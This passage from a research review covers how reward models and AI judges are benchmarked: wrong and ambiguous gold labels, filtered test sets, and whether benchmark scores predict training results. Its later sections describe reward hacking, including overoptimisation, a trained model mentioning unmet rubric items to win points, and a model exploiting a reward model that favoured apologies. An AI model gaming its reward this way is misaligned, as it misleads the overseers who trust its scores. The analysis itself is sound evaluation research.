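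Comparisons still hold when both sides have the same link to the labellers. RewardAnything lost 14.5 points when Yu and colleagues trained and tested it without principles, and 8 points without written reasoning, but all the versions learned from the same four judges. FsfairX's lead over Skywork also holds, because neither model was a labeller. Gemini was a labeller but scored only 72.8%, which is another reason to suspect failed outputs.

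*EVALUESTEER*'s filter relied on GPT-4.1's verdicts. This inflates scores when models are given only the relevant statements, but it does not account for the drop in scores when they are given a full profile. The filter might also favour GPT-4.1-mini, which probably judges the replies much as GPT-4.1 does, but Gemini-2.5-Flash still scored higher than GPT-4.1-mini in most settings.

Zeng and colleagues raise a similar concern about LLMBar's GPTOut subset, where GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers and might recognise them when judging, which would raise its score. A bias towards its own writing would lower it. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 led PaLM 2 by 13.8 points on GPTOut, 13.1 on Neighbor and 13.0 on Manual, so neither effect is visible.

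### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models the probability that a test-taker of ability θ gets an item right:

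P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

In this formula, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates weak from strong test-takers, c is the floor for the weakest and d is the ceiling for the strongest. Stronger models match a correct label more often than weaker models do, even on a hard item, but match a wrong label less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better.

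The researchers flagged 874 items, or 5%. GPT-5.4 read the arguments of models on both sides and classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. This check is not independent, because GPT-5.4 may share the strong models' mistakes, but the researchers also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of items.

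| Test set | Source of the labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, hard pairs | Errors planted in a correct answer | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | Programs that check a constraint | 21% |
| RM-Bench chat, easy pairs | Errors planted in a correct answer | 15% |
| RM-Bench chat, normal pairs | Errors planted in a correct answer | 13% |
| RM-Bench code | Unit tests | 10–12% |
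| RewardBench Chat Hard (mostly LLMBar) | Manual checks | 10% |
| RM-Bench mathematics | Known solutions | 1–3% |

RM-Bench uses the same underlying answers at all three levels, so a failed attempt to plant an error should raise suspicion at every level. The extra 17 to 19 points on the hard chat pairs must therefore come mainly from their design, which pairs a very short correct answer with a full one that contains an error. In one pair, the task is to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer marked as correct restates the task in one sentence without any code, while the other answer supplies a working program.

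Whether such labels are wrong depends on the criterion. Land and Bikel told the models to consider helpfulness and level of detail as well as accuracy, whereas RM-Bench's criterion for chat is correctness alone. A one-sentence summary of a recipe is useless to a cook, but it can contain fewer false statements than a complete recipe. Other labels are wrong under any reasonable criterion. For example, one RM-Bench prompt asks for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, but the answer marked correct is in a different language, Brainfuck.

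Land and Bikel's audit leaves RM-Bench's main finding intact. Skywork's reward model scored far below chance on the hard mathematics and code pairs, where they flagged only 3% of the mathematics labels and 12% of the code labels.

The method flagged 10% of Chat Hard, which is within the range that the small human sample allows for LLMBar. If 81% of those flags are justified, about 8% of the labels are wrong or debatable, and the best open-weight score of 87.6% is close to the ceiling. But the method also flags correct labels when a tempting wrong answer fools mostly strong models. It flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA, a science test whose answers independent experts had confirmed, and LLMBar's adversarial pairs are designed to include tempting wrong answers.

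Benchmarks can inherit errors from earlier tests. One JudgeBench problem asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its path. The right answer is 209.1 metres, but the makers of an earlier test, MMLU-Pro, introduced an error when they converted the problem to multiple choice. JudgeBench inherited the wrong key, so it labels 198.7 metres as correct and 202.7 metres as wrong.

Wrong labels can also reveal that a model has learned the benchmark. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B matched the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with these test sets, or tuned it to them.

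Benchmark builders can get most of the benefit of Land and Bikel's method with a simpler check. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the label, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled, compared with 95% using their own method.

The number of errors an audit finds also depends on who confirms them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three AI arbitrators agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38. The arbitrators differed mainly in how sure they had to be before calling a label wrong.

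### Criteria that leave the answer open

Relabelling can correct a mislabelled item, but it does not help with an ambiguous one, which has no single right answer under the criterion as written.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguity in the narrow sense, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where a term has a clear meaning but no clear boundary. "Balanced" could mean equal space for both sides or space in proportion to the evidence. "Concise" has one meaning, but no word count at which an answer stops being concise. Comparing two answers removes much of the vagueness, because people can usually tell which is more concise. It doesn't settle which meaning of "balanced" applies, so a judge that has to give a verdict must choose one.

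A set of clear criteria can also leave the answer open. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases: the principles all favour one answer, at least two of them conflict, or none of them favours either answer. In the last two cases, the annotator has to decide. More specific principles conflict less often, but they may leave more pairs that none of them covers. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a large share of the training data that Buyl and colleagues examined fell into the last two cases, and annotators sometimes went against the principles even when all the principles favoured the same answer.

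*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a rubric with four criteria doesn't settle which of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" is better. The first answer meets only the first two criteria, by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. The second meets only the other two, by recommending a single option and staying within 12 words. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. The rubric gives no weights, so a gold label for either answer would reflect a choice that the rubric leaves open.

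In 78% of 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people judged pairs of answers on four criteria, one answer was better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. In the remaining 22%, the criteria favored different answers or the two answers tied on all four.

AI judges often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol 200 answer pairs with a verified conflict between criteria, showed each pair in both orders, and allowed the model to withhold a verdict. It named a winner in 176 of 400 cases (44%), and in 119 of those it did not mention the assumption behind its choice. When they told it to withhold a verdict whenever criteria conflict, it named no winners. In a related test, the prompt forbade six open models from deciding by majority, but every choice that stayed the same when the answers swapped places still went to the answer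 that met more criteria. If several AI judges agree on such an item, it may only be because they all count criteria, which is a problem for a benchmark like RABench that takes its labels from AI consensus.

People can also read the same criterion differently, and this may matter more than how they weigh criteria. In MultiPref, another dataset, four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues predicted each person's overall verdict using the rule that an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule was wrong on 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used the person's own criterion scores, and on 28.8% when it used the average scores of the other three people. Only the criterion scores changed, so the whole increase comes from differences in how people scored the same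 answers on the same criteria. Using one other person's scores instead of the average gave almost the same increase.

The 0.6% is probably too low, because someone who already prefers an answer may score it higher on every criterion. But the 28.8% doesn't depend on that person's own criterion scores. A judge whose scores for these answers matched the average of three raters would still contradict the fourth more than a quarter of the time.

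Clearer wording may lead judges to converge on a reading that people do not share. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had another model rewrite the parts of rubrics on which five AI judges disagreed most. This made the judges agree with each other more than rewriting arbitrary parts did, but it did not bring them closer to human annotators.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) treats a written policy as more ambiguous the more people would disagree when applying it to concrete cases. Benchmark builders could test a principle this way before paying for labels, and reword it if annotators disagree on ordinary examples.

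### What discarding disputed items does

PrincipleBench, Multi-Crit and RABench all deal with disagreement by removing the disputed items.

Suppose 80% of the items in a collection are clear, and each annotator labels them correctly 98% of the time. The other 20% are open to judgment, and annotators split 60 to 40 on them. Keeping only the items on which three annotators agree retains 94% of the clear items and 28% of the open ones. The open items then fall from 20% of the set to 7%. A judge that matches the labels on 95% of clear items and 60% of open ones would score 88% on the full collection and 93% on the filtered one.

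The higher score fairly measures whether the judge can apply a criterion when people agree on the result, but it overstates how well the judge will do on real answers, where a fifth of the cases need judgment. The open items that remain also look as certain as the others, although all three annotators may have agreed by chance. In this example, 23% of those items have the label that only a minority of people would choose.

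Discarding can remove far more than a fifth. For NVIDIA's training data, Wang and colleagues began with about 1.2 million principles that a model had extracted from annotators' comments. They dropped the 13.8% that an answer fulfilled only partially, because it was unclear how much "partially" meant. They then required every other annotator of the same answer to mention a similar principle, which left about 100,000. They accept that much of what they lost was probably correct but mentioned by only one person. That loss is acceptable in a training set, but a test set built the same way would measure only the faults that everyone notices.

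One alternative to forced choice, where a rater has to pick one option, is to let the rater mark every reasonable option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares the two. Suppose 60 of 100 raters accept only answer A and 40 accept only answer B. In another case, all 100 find both answers acceptable, but 60 pick A when they have to choose. Forced choice gives 60 to 40 in both cases. If raters can mark both answers, the second case gives 100 to 100 instead. A judge that chooses B contradicts 60 people in the first case and nobody in the second, but a benchmark based on forced choice would count it as wrong in both.

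Builders can also keep disputed items and score them separately. The gold label can be "no winner" when the criterion doesn't favor either response, as in the tests by Pan and colleagues. If people interpret the criterion differently, it is fairest to compare how often the judge agrees with a randomly chosen annotator to how often a second annotator agrees with that annotator.

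## Whether benchmark scores predict results in training

Even with perfect gold labels, a benchmark only measures how well a judge ranks answers collected in advance. Training depends on how the judge scores new answers from the model being trained, so a judge that ranks the collected answers well can still produce a poor model.

### Why accuracy on fixed pairs may not carry over

Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in 100 has a quirk, such as a confident closing line. The judge gives these answers the top score even though they are the worst. It still picks the better answer in about 98% of random pairs. But if a system generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a quirky answer 15% of the time. With 100 answers, that rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each update makes the quirk more common in the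 next batch of answers.

Researchers call the result overoptimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), performance by the true standard improves for a while and then often falls, while the reward model's score almost always keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then trained a language model on the smaller models' scores. This let them compare the score used for training with the gold model's score at every step. Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

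The new answers can also differ from the benchmark's answers, so accuracy on one can be a poor predictor of accuracy on the other. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model on pairs from an existing dataset and another on pairs written by the language model they were about to train. The first ranked 76.2% of the dataset's pairs correctly but 58.7% of the language model's. The second ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs correctly and 66.0% of the language model's. A benchmark made from the dataset would favour the first model by 13 points, although that model is 7 points worse on the language model's own answers, which are the ones that matter in training.

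### Accurate but nearly flat rewards

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, over answers the language model is likely to write.

Suppose a language model gives four answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%:

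| Answer | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.503 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.502 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| Worst | 0.500 | 0.1 |

Judge A orders all six pairs correctly. Judge B swaps the second and third answers, so it gets five of six. In a simple model with one adjustable weight per answer, a training step changes the weight of each answer in proportion to

p × (r − r̄),

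where p is the answer's probability, r is its score and r̄ is the mean score. For the best answer, this is 0.25 × 0.0015, or about 0.0004, under judge A and 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.11, under judge B. The less accurate judge moves the model towards the best answer 300 times as fast.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the guaranteed minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the judge's. For models with one weight per answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate one is fast because it gives a single good answer a far higher score than all the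 others, even if it ranks those others wrongly.

Multiplying judge A's scores by 300 would fix the toy case, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Low variance then means that a reward model separates answers in general but not the ones a particular language model tends to write. The same reward model can therefore give nearly equal scores to one language model's answers and usefully different scores to another's. GRPO, the training method behind RewardAnything, also rescales scores within each group of answers. This magnifies small differences, including meaningless ones, but can't create a difference between equal scores.

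To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They compared five reward models with a sixth, made by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The compressed model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the less accurate models even raised the true reward more than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could start to fall.

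After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations appear to come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately made accurate but low in variance, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful.

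In a second experiment, they used four public reward models with RewardBench scores ranging from 65.4 to 90.9, and which one worked best depended on the language model they trained. The lowest scorer, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so their variance doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Benchmarks should therefore predict best-of-N results better than training results.

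### What general benchmarks have predicted

Several studies have compared benchmark scores with later results, but they used general benchmarks, which test correctness, safety or overall human preference. These studies do not test whether training with a judge that follows stated criteria produces a better model.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different well-regarded reward model. The language model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred answer, and another, picked at random, became the rejected one. They then trained the language model on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models, without knowing which was which.

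The nine models' ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The original Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark Frick and colleagues were introducing. Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best single predictor, and it predicted the ratings better when measured on each reward model's weakest categories instead of averaged across categories. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

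With nine data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true value is probably towards the lower end, because Frick and colleagues tried many measures and highlighted the ones that predicted well. The preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the voters all came from Chatbot Arena, which favours a benchmark from the same source. The language model learned from answers it had generated before training, so it could not develop new ways of exploiting the reward model's errors.

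Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven test sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The average quality of a reward model's selections correlated at 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the figure is weaker evidence that the benchmark helps in choosing between two leading models.

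The benchmark predicted much less in training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, using PPO, an algorithm in which the model keeps writing new answers. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but above a certain threshold, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the language model to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by DPO.

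Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when used in training. All of them had been built from a different model, such as Llama Instruct, than the one being trained. Reward models trained on a different set of prompts also did worse. Changing a training setting did not close the gap, and other benchmarks did not reveal it either. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the top model. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show how much a model would have deteriorated with further training.

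Liu and colleagues found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores brought larger gains from best-of-N sampling on code and mathematics problems. For training, however, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained with it, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different outcomes.

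The design of the test pairs may explain some of the weak correlations. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced RewardMATH, which sets one correct solution against several wrong ones. Its scores correlated strongly with the results of training, while RewardBench's correlated only weakly. The paper recommends making correct and wrong solutions as similar as possible in other respects. If they differ in style, a reward model can pass by recognising style, and training will then reward style instead of mathematics.

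Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, consider predicting overoptimisation a useful tool in designing a benchmark, but advise against making it the end goal. One reason for caution is that giving every response the same reward never causes overoptimisation, because it never changes the model.

### Item accuracy and training with rubrics

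*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the RubricBench team) comes closest to testing whether benchmark scores predict training results when the criteria are stated. The researchers measured how well judges verify rubric items, then trained language models with the same judges.

The reward was the weighted share of a question's rubric items that the judge marked as met. Two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on either medical or scientific questions. They wrote eight answers to each question and learned from the differences between the eight rewards. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. The two models, two subjects and two judges make eight settings. Each subject has two test sets, which gives 16 comparisons for each change to the judge.

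Zhang and colleagues measured the judges directly, using answers and verdicts collected from the training runs. They measured accuracy by comparing the verdicts with the majority verdict of three larger models. They measured consistency by having GPT-OSS-120B check whether the judge's explanation supported its verdict. They tested stability by repeating each judgment five times and by trying stricter and more lenient instructions.

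They report how often each version of the judge did better, not correlation coefficients. The table summarises the effect of three changes to a standard judge, which receives one item per call and writes an explanation before answering yes or no.

| Change to the judge | Item accuracy | Tied rewards | Results after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Lower in all 4 settings with GPT-OSS-20B, higher in 3 of 4 with Qwen2.5-3B | Fewer in 8 of 8 settings | Better in 10 of 16 |
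| Verdict before explanation | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 settings | No clear pattern | Better in 12 of 16, equal in 2 |
| Whole rubric in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | More in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 |

The ratings are the main evidence that a less accurate judge can be more useful in training. With GPT-OSS-20B, they lowered accuracy in every setting but improved the trained model in seven of eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help by separating answers that a yes-or-no verdict treats as equal. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the model learns nothing about which of the six is best.

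But the two accuracy figures measure different things. A yes-or-no verdict is scored as either right or wrong, while a rating loses credit in proportion to its distance from the larger models' average. If a judge rates a clearly met item 9 when the average is 9.7, it loses 7% of the credit, while a yes-or-no judge that answers yes gets full credit. Ratings can therefore score lower even when they contain as much information.

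Ties do not fully explain the training results either. When the 3B judge gave its verdict before its explanation, ties on medical questions rose from 36% to 44% for the smaller language model, but the trained model improved on both medical tests. In another setting, GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without any explanation, and all eight answers received the same reward in 39% of groups, up from 6%. The model being trained learns nothing from those groups, yet it scored 0.262 and 0.323 after training, against 0.261 and 0.321 with explanations. The tie counts come from a single training run per setting, but an increase this large should have affected the scores if ties were the main obstacle.

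Putting the verdict before the explanation improved both the judgments and the training. It helped most with the weaker judge, where it did better in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then stick to it. GPT-4 similarly scored lower on LLMBar when it had to explain itself first.

Most of the gains and losses are small. Switching GPT-OSS-20B from verdicts to ratings raised the test score by an average of 1.1 points out of 100. Replacing the 3B judge with GPT-OSS-20B, in the standard format, also raised it by 1.1 points. The overall result for ratings could be chance, because an equally good version would still win at least 10 of 16 comparisons 23% of the time. The result for whole rubrics in one call could also be chance. With a larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ratings did better in three of four comparisons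 and whole rubrics in two of four.

Judges were useful even when the language model was not trained. Zhang and colleagues had two judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, each choose the best of several answers using the full rubric. The chosen answers beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. Part of this gain comes from the rubric itself, because the final grader also used it and the language model never saw it.

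Judges did worse when they chose between unfinished answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, letting GPT-OSS-20B pick which partial answers to continue lowered the score from 55.1 to 40.5 with the smallest search and to 51.0 with the largest. A judge that can check a finished answer against a rubric may not be able to tell which partial answer will lead to a good one.

### Two demonstrations with stated principles

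Yu and colleagues used RewardAnything to train Qwen3-8B with 2,000 safety prompts and one principle. The principle was to refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and offer gentle explanations and alternatives when refusing. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same way with a Skywork reward model, which had a leading score on RM-Bench's safety prompts.

The model trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe requests than either the original model or the one trained with Skywork. It still refused most unsafe requests but more often added constructive advice. On MT-Bench, GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers to those of the other two models. This is the more direct of the two demonstrations because the change in how the model refused matches the principle.

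This comparison does not isolate the effect of the principle. The Skywork model does not use the principle, but it also differs from RewardAnything in its training data and format. RewardAnything also started from Qwen3-8B, the model in training, and Malik and colleagues found that such a match matters. GPT-4.1 helped write the labels that RewardAnything learned from, so GPT-4.1's judgments on MT-Bench may partly reflect the same preferences it expressed in those labels. Training Qwen3-8B again with RewardAnything and a different principle would have been a better control.

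Wang and colleagues ran a larger demonstration. They trained Qwen3-32B with their generative reward model, which received a different principle for each training example. Qwen3-32B never saw the principles. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-32B with their Bradley-Terry model. In a separate experiment, they used their scalar model with principles to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Arena Hard v2 consists mostly of difficult coding and mathematics questions, and WildBench consists of requests from real users.

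| Language model and reward model | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| With the generative model | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |
| With the Bradley-Terry model | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B before training | 8.29 | 5.7 | 52.5 |
| With the scalar model | 9.17 | 11.9 | 59.2 |

In the first comparison, the generative model did better in training than the Bradley-Terry model. It also scores higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, by 7.7 and 12.5 points respectively. PrincipleBench ranks the two models in the opposite order, even though the Bradley-Terry model has no access to the principles.

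The scalar model leads on PrincipleBench but trails the generative model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The language model trained with it also finished far behind, so the final scores again follow the order on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the generative model's written reasoning. But the two experiments began with different language models, and Llama, which was trained with the scalar model, was already 38 points behind on Arena Hard v2. Llama improved more on MT-Bench (0.88 against 0.12) and WildBench (6.7 against 2.8), but less on Arena Hard v2 (6.2 against 11.6). A weaker model has more room to improve, so these gains aren't comparable either, and the experiment can't show which reward model is better for training.

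All three final tests depend heavily on correctness, as do RM-Bench and JudgeBench, so one would expect their results to agree. A reward model that is good at penalising repetition will get little credit for it on coding problems, so these results don't make PrincipleBench a bad measure of what it tests. Wang and colleagues say that principles other than correctness might matter more in areas such as role play, which they did not test.

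The effect of the principles is also unclear, because the generative model differs from the Bradley-Terry model in other ways. It reasons before judging, and it started from Qwen3-32B, the same model that was then trained with its rewards. The way its reward is calculated may also help. The reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which is 4.6 when the probability of "Yes" is 99% and 6.9 when it is 99.9%, so two answers that both satisfy the principle can still get different rewards. This avoids ties, but some of the differences may reflect only noise in the judge's confidence.

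### How a model can exploit a rubric

A language model trained on a rubric can gain points for items it hasn't met if the judge wrongly accepts them. Suppose a rubric has eight items, each worth one point, and the judge accepts 90% of met items and 10% of ordinary unmet ones. But when an answer mentions an unmet item's subject, the judge accepts that item 60% of the time. An honest answer that meets six items and ignores the other two has an expected score of 5.6. An answer that meets only four and mentions the other four in passing has an expected score of 6.0. Training would favour the second answer, even though the judge would have a balanced accuracy of 90% on a benchmark without such answers.

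A single accuracy figure understates the danger of wrong acceptances in training. They reward the model for something it did not do, which is riskier than withholding a reward it earned. The judges in MCJudgeBench leaned toward wrong acceptances, often marking partly met items as met. Zhang and colleagues' 3B judge did too when it saw a whole rubric in one call. It accepted more items at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and in the middle, and became worse at rejecting unmet ones.

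*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a language model exploited a general reward model rather than a rubric. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A benchmark would reveal this only if its pairs included needless apologies. The paper compared the language model's internal activations on eight answers that exploited the reward and eight normal answers, and found clear differences. Its method uses such activations to keep updating the reward model during training, so that the language model can't keep exploiting one fixed pattern.

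A rubric can also reward bad answers even when every verdict is correct. If a medical rubric lists five facts to include but has no item about false statements, an answer with all five facts and three dangerous errors gets full marks. No benchmark for judges can detect this problem, because the judge has made no mistake.

The final evaluation can miss it as well. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to grade their trained models with the same kind of rubrics that had provided the reward. A stronger grader can catch answers that fooled only the weaker judge, but not answers that exploit a gap in the rubric or an error both judges make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the trained system with new human judgments and adversarial prompts, which do not depend on the reward model.

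### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment is a flip test on trained models. Researchers would choose about 30 judges with a wide range of flip-test scores and use each one to train two copies of the same small language model. They would train one copy under "among correct answers, prefer the plainest wording" and the other under "among correct answers, prefer the most technical wording", keeping the prompts and all other settings the same.

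If a judge ignores the criterion, both copies receive the same rewards and should differ only by chance. The gap between them measures how much the criterion affected the trained model. People who don't know which copy is which could compare the wording, and checking answers against known solutions could show whether correctness suffered. Training several copies with the same judge and criterion would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

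The researchers could then compare the gap with each judge's flip-test accuracy, accuracy on rubric items, RM-Bench score and reward variance on the starting model's answers. They should also record each judge's base model, since a mismatch could hide the effect of everything else. With 30 judges, a correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.88, much narrower than the interval from nine reward models.

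The experiment requires at least 60 training runs. NVIDIA's main run with Qwen3-32B took about 6,900 GPU-hours, so most researchers could not do 60 runs of that size, but models of the size that Zhang and colleagues used would need far less compute. Best-of-N would need less still and could serve as a first step. Each judge would choose from the same 40 answers under both criteria, and people would check whether its two choices differ in the way the criteria require. Training with a judge that fails this check is unlikely to teach a model the criterion.
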